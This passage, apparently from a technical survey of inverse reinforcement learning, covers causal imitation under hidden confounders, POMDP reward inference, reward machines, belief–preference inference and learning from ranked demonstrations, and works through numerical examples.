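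The accuracy gains in intensive care are weak evidence that the method describes clinicians' goals better than earlier methods did. With 30 centres and four actions, the learner has 120 parameters per stay, while the average stay contains about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps many of those parameters small, but the learner still fits them to the same actions used to measure its accuracy. Benac and colleagues note that earlier methods matched only 50–60% of actions on this task, but those methods did not have separate parameters for each patient.

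The perturbation can also be small when the record is incomplete. The commuter who takes Back Street every day because of the nursery behaves consistently, so ordinary IRL can explain every trip with a dislike of speed. The perturbation would then be close to zero, even though the data omit the only reason for the choice. The shared reward r̄ may be wrong for the same reason. In the medical example, it ranks B above A for everyone, and the second phase does not change that ranking.

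### When imitation is still possible

A learner may be able to perform as well as the demonstrator without recovering the missing variable. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) use a causal diagram to determine when this is possible. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. They call a demonstrator's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy that matches the demonstrator's distribution of rewards in every environment that fits the diagram.

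Their test, the π-backdoor criterion, has two steps:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining path between the action and the reward comes from something other than the action's own effect.
2. Look for a set of recorded variables, none of them affected by the action, that blocks all the remaining paths.

If such a set exists, the learner can copy how often the demonstrator takes each action given those variables. If none exists, the learner cannot be sure from the diagram alone that imitation will succeed. In the medical example, blood pressure affects both the treatment and the recovery, and nothing in the record blocks that path. If the doctors had instead taken whichever drug was on the nearer shelf, and either drug worked equally well for everyone, the data would look the same, but giving A to a random quarter of patients would work as well as the doctors' choices did.

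Using more of the recorded variables can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated a driver who responds to the tail light of the car in front, which drone footage does not show. The footage does show whether a car on the left is braking, which depends on both the tail light and the weather. A learner that uses this braking as a clue to the tail light also responds to the weather, which affects the reward. The distance between its reward distribution and the driver's was 0.2937, compared with 0.0018 for a learner that used only the speed of the car in front.

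When the test fails, the learner can sometimes use a recorded variable S that carries the whole effect of the action on the reward. The learner then chooses a policy that makes S as common as it was in the demonstrations. Suppose S occurs in 60% of the demonstrations, and the learner can work out that it would occur 30% of the time if everyone took action 0 and 80% if everyone took action 1. Taking action 1 with probability (60 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 60% reproduces the demonstrated rate of S.

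*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to sequences of decisions, and *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to IRL. In one of the latter paper's examples, a driver listens for car horns that the data omit and always responds correctly. As a result, every action in the data earns the full reward in every recorded situation. Ordinary IRL infers that all actions are equally good, and its policy earns a reward of 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

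Their method keeps Syed and Schapire's game against the least favourable reward:

min over π, max over r of Σ r(x, z) [ ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z) ]

The action is x, and z is the recorded variables that the policy uses. ρ is how often each combination occurs in the demonstrations, and ρ_π is how often it would occur under the learner's policy. The causal diagram determines which variables the policy may use and how to compute ρ_π. If the value of the game is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator. In a simulation based on real highway data, the learner was also given the information that the reward changed in a consistent direction with the recorded variables, and it outperformed the driver. Causal cloning matched the driver, and ordinary IRL and cloning did worse. However, r(x, z) is an average over the hidden variables, so it does not show what the demonstrator wanted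 when those variables took particular values.

If hidden variables may affect everything, there is no guarantee to be had. In 2024, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that some environment consistent with the data always exists in which every policy available to the learner does worse than the demonstrator. They use a bound on what an action would earn if everyone took it. If r̃ is the average reward of those who received action x, P is the share who received it, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

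r̃P ≤ reward if everyone received x ≤ r̃P + (1 − P)

Suppose all the doctors' patients recovered. A quarter received A and the rest received B, but the data do not show how either group would have done on the other treatment. Giving A to everyone might therefore cure anywhere from 25% to 100% of patients, and giving B to everyone might cure from 75% to 100%. No policy without access to blood pressure is certain to match the doctors' 100%. Ruan and colleagues also give algorithms for cases where the hidden variables affect only the rewards or only the transitions.

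Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish variables that only the demonstrator saw from noise that neither the demonstrator nor the learner saw. To remove the effect of the noise, they use earlier parts of the trajectory as instruments, quantities that help predict the current state but are unrelated to the current noise.

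Until recently, causal methods worked only on short, simple tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested them on simulated robots in mazes, where wind disturbed both the robot's movement and its compass. Methods that used the compass almost never reached the goal, because the wind changed between training and testing. Causal cloning achieved 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot. Tagor and colleagues also combined causal selection of variables with newer IRL algorithms and averaged about 90% across their tasks. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only a fixed window of recent steps, which assumes that earlier ones have no direct influence.

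All these guarantees depend on the causal diagram, which the analyst must supply. The method of Benac and colleagues requires no diagram, but it does not determine whether a policy learned from the data would be safe to use.

### Acting with less information than the demonstrator

A robot may have to act without information that its demonstrator had, even if the reward function is known. Matching the demonstrator's feature expectation may then be impossible. In the medical example, the doctors' average for "patient cured" is 1, but a policy without access to blood pressure cannot exceed 0.75. A maximum-entropy learner would raise the weight on cures at every step, but its policy would never match the doctors' average.

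Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, model the learner's situation as a POMDP. For the current weights w, the learner solves

maximise H(π) + w·( μ(π) − μ_E ), with P(task rule holds) ≥ p

where H is causal entropy, μ_E is the demonstrator's feature expectation and p is a required probability. The policy may depend only on what the learner observes, and optionally on a small memory. Because matching is now part of the objective, the planning problem has a solution even when an exact match is impossible. The task rule is a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter a trap" or "visit A before B".

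Restricting the policy to observations makes the planning problem nonconvex. Djeumou and colleagues approximate the problem linearly around the current policy, solve the resulting linear program and check whether the new policy is better. If it is, they allow a larger change in the next round; otherwise, they keep the old policy and try a smaller change. The method handled problems with tens of thousands of states.

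In their main test, an agent had to leave a maze quickly and avoid traps, but it could see only the walls next to it, so it could not tell many squares apart. The learner received ten trajectories from a demonstrator who either saw the whole maze or had the learner's limited view. Without memory or a task rule, the learner earned 57% less when the demonstrator saw the whole maze than when the demonstrator had the limited view. Memory reduced the loss to 18%. A task rule requiring the agent to avoid the traps with at least 90% probability almost eliminated the loss.

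The demonstrator who saw everything in this maze earned 48.22, only slightly more than the 47.83 earned by the one with the limited view. Most of the learner's loss therefore came from studying behaviour it could not reproduce. A demonstrator restricted to the learner's sensors would have been a better teacher, where one was available. The task rule helped partly because it supplied some of the answer, since avoiding traps was one of the three features whose weights the learner had to infer. The method also requires known transition probabilities and a known model of the learner's sensors.

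### Recovering hidden stages of a task

Sometimes the missing variable is the demonstrator's place in a sequence of subtasks. A guard who patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order will leave the same corridor in different directions, depending on which room comes next. The data include the guard's position but not the current subtask. However, the subtask depends on where the guard has already been, so the learner can infer it from earlier positions.

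Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, represent the stages as a reward machine. This is a small graph whose nodes are stages. Each recorded event, such as entering room B, moves the machine to a particular node, and the reward depends on the node and the event. The learner recovers it as follows:

1. Compare the demonstrator's action probabilities in the same state after different histories of events. If they differ, the two histories must have led to different nodes.
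2. Look for the smallest graph that separates all such pairs. A SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false assignments satisfying a list of logical constraints, tries one node, then two, and so on.
3. Add the node to the state and use ordinary IRL to find the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers the reward machine, up to differences that never affect behaviour, if the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities for all histories up to length

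|S| × u²

where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes. To see why this is enough, imagine running two candidate machines side by side. Together with the environment, they have at most |S| × u² combined configurations. A longer history must repeat one of them, so the learner can cut out the loop and reach the same configuration with a shorter history. Any disagreement between the candidates therefore shows up within that length.

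The patrol task had 16 states and four nodes, so the guarantee requires histories of up to 256 events. In practice, histories of six events were enough. The solver found six solutions, all the same machine with its nodes renamed. Adding a hallway between the rooms increased the history length from six events to nine, because the guard took longer to reach each stage. The method also recovered a task in which a robot had to stack blocks in three arrangements in order.

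In another block-stacking task, the robot earned a lasting reward for making two arrangements in order, but if it made a forbidden arrangement on the way, it received a small immediate reward and nothing afterwards. Once it had succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random in both cases, and the learner could not tell them apart by what came next. The learner found more than 1,000 consistent machines with up to four nodes. When limited to three nodes, it found only one, not counting renamed versions, but this was smaller than the true machine.

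The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy policy and that the learner has that policy's exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of demonstrations for future work. This gap is substantial because estimated probabilities almost always differ slightly between histories. A learner that treated every difference as real would infer false stages, and one that ignored small differences could miss real stages.

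## Demonstrators who see only part of the state

Either the learner or the demonstrator may have information that the other lacks. Suppose a commuter gives speed a weight of 2 and quiet a weight of 1, so the Highway is worth 6 and Park Road 4. On one morning in five, an accident cuts the Highway's speed score from 3 to 0, and the commuter cannot find out before leaving. The Highway is worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 on average, so the commuter does best by taking it every day.

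An analyst then adds the city's accident records to the log. One morning in five, the commuter now appears to choose a route worth nothing over one worth 4. If the learner assumes that the commuter knew about the accidents, the Highway has to be the best route on both kinds of morning:

- Clear mornings: w_speed ≥ w_quiet and 3w_speed ≥ w_quiet
- Accident mornings: 0 ≥ w_speed + 2w_quiet and 0 ≥ w_quiet

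Every non-zero solution has a negative weight on quiet. The extra data have led the learner to infer wrongly that the commuter dislikes quiet.

The learner should instead judge the choice by what the commuter could know. The Highway's average speed score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it is at least as good as Park Road if 2.4w_speed ≥ w_speed + 2w_quiet, which simplifies to w_quiet ≤ 0.7w_speed, a condition the true weights satisfy.

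### Beliefs and how they change

The commuter makes one decision with fixed odds. In longer tasks, the demonstrator learns along the way, and a POMDP describes how. It adds three things to an MDP:

(S, A, Z, T, O, R, b₀, γ)

Z is the set of possible observations. O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z after action a leads to state s′. The initial belief b₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.

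The agent never sees the state, so it acts on its belief b. After taking action a and observing z, it updates the belief with Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a)

The sum over the possible previous states s gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O raises the probability of states that would make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

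In the Tiger problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. It listens, at a cost of 1, and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update only has to multiply each probability by the chance of hearing that sound:

- Tiger on the left: 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425
- Tiger on the right: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so the agent listens again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the belief rises to 0.97 and opening the right door is worth 6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the belief goes back to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.75, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side where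 it heard the tiger less often.

This looks foolish to an observer who can see the tiger. The agent takes a penalty at least twice to get information the observer already has, and it still opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time. A learner that assumed the agent could also see the tiger would have to infer that the agent finds listening rewarding in itself.

A partial view can also make preferences easier to infer. Suppose someone gets one chance to open a door or walk away. If they can see through the doors, they will take the prize however much they fear the tiger, so an observer learns nothing from their choice about how bad the tiger is. If they walk away when they are 85% sure but open the door when they are 97% sure, the tiger must be between about 6 and 32 times as bad as the prize is good. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, for single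 yes-or-no decisions, more uncertainty makes it easier to identify how a person weighs one type of mistake against another. Uncertain decisions can reveal the exact trade-off even if the person decides suboptimally. In the tiger example, though, the inference works only because the observer knows how sure the person was.

### Inferring a reward from a known policy

Choi and Kim extended the optimality inequalities to POMDPs. An agent that acts on beliefs is in effect solving an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the reward for a belief is an average over states:

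R(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

This average is linear in the unknown rewards, so the inequalities remain linear. But there are infinitely many beliefs and infinitely many policies to compare.

To make the problem finite, Choi and Kim write the demonstrator's policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node gives an action and each observation leads to a next node. The Tiger policy needs five nodes: one for the start, two for having heard the tiger once on the left or right, and two for opening the left or right door. The learner checks the inequalities only at beliefs that the demonstrator reaches. They compare three ways of generating the alternatives that the demonstrator's policy must beat.

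The simplest method is to change one step of the policy in every possible way. At each node, the learner tries every action and every assignment of next nodes to observations. With 5 nodes, 3 actions and 2 observations, the Tiger problem has 5 × 3 × 5² = 375 alternatives.

The dynamic-programming method generates each new first step once instead of once per existing node, which leaves 3 × 5² = 75 new nodes. This is justified by a policy improvement theorem, which states that if a controller is not optimal, at least one of these new nodes must do better at some belief.

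The witness-theorem method keeps a node's action and changes the next node for only one observation. A node's value is a sum over observations, so if several changes together improve it, at least one of them must improve it on its own. This leaves at most 5² × 2 = 50 alternatives for the Tiger problem, and the actual number was 39. For an action that the demonstrator never takes, the method has no node to modify and uses dynamic programming instead.

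The savings matter because the first two methods scale exponentially with the number of observations. The experiments used five standard problems. In the maze problem, the agent senses only whether it has reached the goal, and in the grid problem, it senses only adjacent walls. In Heaven/Hell, it can visit a priest to find out which of two exits is heaven. In Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to tell good rocks from bad ones.

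| Problem | Alternatives, one-step changes | Alternatives, dynamic programming | Alternatives, witness theorem | Seconds, witness theorem | Value lost under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Maze | 54 | 18 | 12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Heaven/Hell | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 | 6.20 | 0 |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 | 3.77 | 13.42 |

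Only the witness-theorem method could solve Heaven/Hell. On the grid, it took 1.54 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for the method using one-step changes. With a suitable penalty λ on the size of the rewards, all three methods produced the same reward function wherever they could run, so the faster method was no less accurate.

The Rock Sample result comes from the ambiguity of the inequalities. The demonstrator's policy and the learned policy had equal value under the learned reward, but under the true reward the demonstrator's policy was worth 21.11 and the learned policy was worth nearly two-thirds less. Choi and Kim suspect that the cause is their sum-of-margins rule for choosing among feasible rewards. All three sets of inequalities are also necessary but not sufficient conditions, because they cover only some policies and beliefs.

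The learner can also reach a loss of zero without finding the true reward. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward is 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell. The learned reward gives 1 for moving in the demonstrator's direction, first to the priest and then to heaven, so it doesn't separate the goal from the search for information. If a sign at the start showed which exit was heaven, an agent with the true reward would skip the priest, but one with the learned reward would still have a reason to visit.

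### Inferring a reward from trajectories

Usually the learner has only records of what the demonstrator did. Choi and Kim give three algorithms for this case, all based on the loop of planning, comparing and adjusting the weights that Ng and Russell introduced. Each algorithm first reconstructs the demonstrator's beliefs by running the update formula through the recorded actions and observations. It then averages the features over each belief:

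φ(b, a) = Σ b(s) φ(s, a)

If the agent opens the right door when it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, that action counts 0.97 toward finding the prize and 0.03 toward finding the tiger.

The margin-between-values algorithm compares the value of the demonstrator's policy with the values of other policies, at every belief in the trajectories. A linear program chooses the weights that maximise

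Σ p( V(demonstrator, b) − V(π, b) ) − λ Σ |R(s, a)|

where the first sum runs over beliefs b and policies π, and p doubles negative margins as before. Including all the beliefs narrows the choice of weights more than using only the starting belief. However, another policy may never reach some of them, so its value there is undefined. The algorithm substitutes the value of that policy's best node, which may be too high.

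The margin-between-feature-expectations algorithm adapts Abbeel and Ng's quadratic program, and the projection algorithm adapts their simpler version. Both algorithms need values only at the starting belief. Abbeel and Ng could mix the policies they found, but no single reward function produces the mixture. Choi and Kim therefore return the reward whose best policy has the feature expectation closest to the demonstrator's.

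They tested the algorithms on 2,000 trajectories per problem. The table shows the value of each learned policy under the true reward.

| Problem and features | Demonstrator | Margin between values | Margin between feature expectations | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Maze | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heaven/Hell, essential features | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
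| Heaven/Hell, one feature per state | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell, one per state and action | 8.64 | 8.47 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample, essential features | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| Rock Sample, a few redundant features | 21.11 | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| Rock Sample, 1,024 features | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

With good features, all three came close to the demonstrator, even on Rock Sample. With 1,024 mostly redundant features, comparing values failed badly. Choi and Kim explain that very different weights can produce almost the same value, so a small difference in value is weak evidence that the weights are right, whereas feature expectations do not depend on the weights. Comparing feature expectations also needed the fewest trajectories in the Tiger problem. The projection algorithm did worst with very few trajectories but improved quickly as more were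 added.

Solving POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average. The largest Rock Sample run with the margin-between-values algorithm took more than eight hours on a problem with only 129 states.

These conditions are favourable because the demonstrators followed near-optimal policies computed by a planner, and the learner knew the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the initial belief. The learner also had a record of every observation the demonstrators received. A robot's log can provide such a record, but there is no complete record of what a person saw, heard and remembered.

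### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

When the demonstrator's beliefs are private, the learner has to infer them from the same actions it uses to infer the reward. Suppose we know that the commuter takes the Highway every day, but not how likely they think an accident is. Call that probability q. If the commuter likes speed, the Highway beats Park Road when

w_quiet / w_speed ≤ 1 − 1.5q

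The log fits a commuter who never expects accidents and values quiet as much as speed. It also fits one who expects an accident every other day, but only if that commuter values quiet at most a quarter as much as speed. The learner can therefore identify only which combinations of belief and weights are plausible.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, compute a probability for every such combination. They describe an agent by the utility of each outcome, its initial belief, how strongly it discounts the future, how it anticipates its own discounting, and how noisy its choices are. They then update a prior over all five, as Bayesian IRL updates a prior over the reward alone.

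The agent is Boltzmann-rational, but it calculates the value of each action using its own belief and its own discounting. It discounts hyperbolically, so an outcome d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full utility. With k = 1 and time in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. Yet it also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and will change its mind when the 30th day arrives. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

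In their main example, agents walk around a small town looking for lunch. Beth takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, although a shorter one would take her past a Donut Store. She may be avoiding temptation. But her route passes a closed Noodle Shop, and if she thought it was open, she may have been heading there and settled for the cafe. The model keeps both explanations and works out how they depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the Noodle Shop was open, she must like noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she likes them.

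In another example, an agent goes to the Donut Store twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, because an agent who takes a longer route to avoid the Donut Store probably does not want to end up there.

Evans and colleagues checked the model against human judgement. They asked 71 people to explain one of two walks in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew. People and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. When another 50 people saw the three lunches, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is close to the model's 0.59 but also consistent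 with an even split. Human judgement is a limited standard too, since people's guesses about others can be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives.

### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

People can also be wrong about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a demonstrator who acts sensibly but is wrong about the transition probabilities. For example, a driver may skid on an icy road because they expect the car to respond as it does on a dry one.

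The method separates the demonstrator's beliefs from their reward by starting with tasks whose reward the learner already knows. For example, we can assume that a commuter with a plane to catch cares only about speed. If they still take Park Road, they probably think it is faster than the Highway. The learner can then use that belief to interpret the commuter's trips on ordinary mornings.

In general, the learner fits the believed transition probabilities T and the action values Q together, by minimising

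−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [ Q(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]²

The first term favours action values that explain the recorded actions. The second penalises violations of the soft Bellman equations, with strength ρ. V and the policy π follow from Q as in maximum causal entropy. Here T describes what the person expects to happen, which may never happen.

One task is not enough to infer what a person expects their actions to do, because if the goal is always the same, any action is consistent with the person expecting it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some action could produce, which helped when the person's mistaken beliefs were not too far from the truth.

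In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the reward of a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs. It recovered accurate rewards once it used the beliefs learned from the tasks with known rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Known rewards rule out combinations of belief and preference that would otherwise fit the demonstrations equally well.

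Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The beliefs inferred from their play were those of someone playing a slower game. An assistant program then inferred from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

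The results are strong evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the players believed the game was slower. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The study measured how well the assistant helped and did not try to infer an unknown reward from human play.

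### Private observations and inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face the private-observation problem whenever they study an animal, because they know where it is and what it does but not what it perceives. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) infer the animal's reward, its assumptions about the world and the noise in its senses together. They call its behaviour "rational but not optimal", meaning that the animal does the best it can according to a model of the world that may be wrong.

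Let θ be the parameters of the animal's internal model, including its reward. The method works as follows:

1. Train one neural network to act well for every θ in a chosen range, taking the belief and θ as inputs. This avoids solving a new POMDP for each candidate θ.
2. Start with a guess at θ and draw possible sequences of observations that could have led to the recorded actions.
3. Compute the belief that each sequence would have produced.
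4. Adjust θ to make the observations and actions more probable, then return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 are a form of expectation-maximization, with the animal's observations as the missing data. In step 4, the learner maximises

Σ [ log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) ]

over the sampled sequences, where oₜ is the observation and bₜ the belief at time t. The real transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on what the animal thinks.

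Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a task that neuroscientists already use with animals. A "firefly" blinks on the ground in a virtual world, and the animal has to stop near that spot. The ground has no landmarks, so the animal must estimate its position from the ground's apparent motion. The method recovered parameters close to the true ones from 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 steps each.

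However, the animals were simulated and followed the same kind of model that the learner was fitting. The test therefore shows only that the learner can find the right parameters when the right model is among its candidates. A real animal might forget where the firefly was or update its beliefs in some other way, and the test did not cover those cases.

### Tests that do not require the agent's observations

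Economists take a different approach, called revealed preference, which first tests whether any utility function could explain the choices. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each week. In the first week, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so the shopper preferred the first basket in week one and the second in week two. No fixed preference for more food over less can explain both choices.

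Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies this idea to machines such as radars that adapt to what they detect. The central result is Afriat's theorem. Let αₖ be the prices and βₖ the purchases on occasion k. Some utility function that always increases with quantity explains the data exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that

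φⱼ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ·(βⱼ − βₖ) ≤ 0 for every pair of occasions j and k

A linear program can check this, and any solution gives a utility function that fits. Many others will fit too, so Krishnamurthy argues for keeping the whole set and using it to predict future choices.

A Bayesian version deals with agents who act on uncertain information. Krishnamurthy considers an agent that also optimises how it observes the world, so the analyst must explain the accuracy of its observations too. Rawat and Rust describe a related method by Hoiles and colleagues (2020) for agents that incur a penalty for attention. The method tests whether the choices fit such an agent and estimates both the reward and the attention penalty.

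A simple inequality shows how an analyst can do without a model of the observations. Take all the occasions on which an agent chose action a, and let P(s | a) be the share of them on which the state was s. If the agent makes good use of accurate beliefs, then for every other action a′

Σ P(s | a) R(s, a) ≥ Σ P(s | a) R(s, a′)

Whenever the agent chose action a, a must have looked at least as good as a′ given what the agent had observed. So a is also at least as good as a′ on average over all the observations that led the agent to choose a.

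Suppose the commuter hears about half of the accidents on the radio and takes Park Road on those mornings. An accident then affects 11% of the mornings on which they take the Highway. From that percentage, the analyst can infer that w_quiet is at most 0.83w_speed, even without knowing about the radio. Every Park Road morning has an accident, so the analyst can also infer that w_quiet is at least −0.5w_speed. The commuter's partial information therefore narrows the range on both sides.

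### What separates beliefs from preferences

The inequality fails if the commuter wrongly believes that accidents almost never happen. The inequality relies on what economists call rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 431 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while the person's policy supplies only 30.

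Assuming rational expectations removes most of the unknowns, because the analyst can estimate the real transition probabilities from data and attribute them to the person. Rawat and Rust point out that model-free methods such as GLADIUS also rely on this assumption. These methods never estimate the probabilities, but they learn from what actually followed each action, which implicitly assumes that the person's expectations were accurate.

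The alternative is to know the reward and infer the beliefs, as in the first stage of Reddy and colleagues' method. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the choice of where to serve then reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs lead servers to play suboptimally. That conclusion depends on the assumed reward, because if a server also wanted to save energy for the next game, that preference could appear in the analysis as a false belief.

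## Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

The commuter's 28 trips away from Park Road may have been serious mistakes or minor ones, depending on the weights we are trying to infer. We can't tell which from the commuter's log alone, because it contains nothing to compare the commuter with. We can make a comparison if we observe several people who want the same thing but differ in skill, or several attempts by one person. If we know which attempt went better, the differences between it and the worse one are evidence about the reward.

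### Ranked trajectories

Suppose Park Road closes for a month after the tunnel opens. The commuter tries the other three routes and ranks the tunnel first, the Highway second and Back Street last. With a linear reward, the ranking gives two inequalities:

- Tunnel over Highway: 2w_speed + w_quiet > 3w_speed, so w_quiet > w_speed
- Highway over Back Street: 3w_speed > w_quiet

The commuter therefore likes both features, and likes quiet one to three times as much as speed. Park Road's reward exceeds the tunnel's by w_quiet − w_speed, so Park Road must be better than all three routes, although no trip used it.

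Going from the Highway to the tunnel trades one point of speed for one point of quiet, and going from the tunnel to Park Road makes the same trade. The extrapolation is justified only if the commuter still gains from the second trade. If the commuter values quiet only up to a score of 1, Park Road is worse than the tunnel. Too few comparisons can also mislead the learner. The tunnel and Back Street differ only in speed, so a learner that starts from zero weights and knows only that the tunnel beats Back Street will raise the weight on speed alone. It will then recommend the Highway, which the commuter likes less than the tunnel.

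Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, apply this idea to neural networks in a method called T-REX. If r(τ) is the total reward that the network gives to trajectory τ, the model of a ranking is

P(τⱼ ranks above τᵢ) = exp r(τⱼ) / ( exp r(τᵢ) + exp r(τⱼ) )

which is the Boltzmann choice rule for two options. T-REX chooses the network that makes the given rankings most probable. It needs no record of the demonstrator's actions and does no planning until the reward is finished. To get enough training data from a dozen trajectories, it compares thousands of short fragments and assumes that a fragment of a better trajectory is better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good game can contain a bad stretch.

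In the main tests, the researchers took demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and ranked them by their true scores. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, T-REX tolerated wrong rankings for up to about 15% of pairs. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. It also learned useful rewards when Brown and colleagues replaced the ranking with the order in which a learning program had produced the trajectories, so observing a beginner improve may be enough.

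T-REX failed in some cases. It scored zero in the game Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, and in Pong it learned a reward that favored long games with no clear winner. With one set of demonstrations for a four-legged robot, its policy performed worse than the demonstrator.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees an improvement. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any state, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. The learned policy beats the demonstrations on average if

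demonstrator's suboptimality gap > D + 2e / (1 − γ)

where D is the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the best one. The demonstrator has to be bad enough to leave room for improvement, and the learner accurate enough to use it. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per state already requires a gap of more than 0.2. The condition concerns the demonstrator's average, so it does not guarantee a policy better than the best single demonstration. Checking it also requires the true reward.

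The same paper explains that rankings reduce ambiguity because a complete ranking adds inequalities among the alternatives, while knowing only the best policy gives one inequality for each alternative. If each comparison ruled out a random half of the remaining weights, seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them, though real comparisons are rarely so independent.

### Rankings made by adding noise

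People find ranking tedious, and old recordings often come without any ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum therefore generate one automatically in a method called D-REX:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the demonstrations.
2. Run it with increasing amounts of noise. At noise level η, it takes a random action with probability η and the clone's action otherwise.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
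4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on that reward.

The method assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as noise increases. If the clone acts optimally in a fraction q of its decisions and there are many possible actions, adding noise at level η makes it err in about 1 − q(1 − η) of them. A clone that is right 60% of the time errs in 40% of decisions without noise and 70% at η = 0.5. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious.

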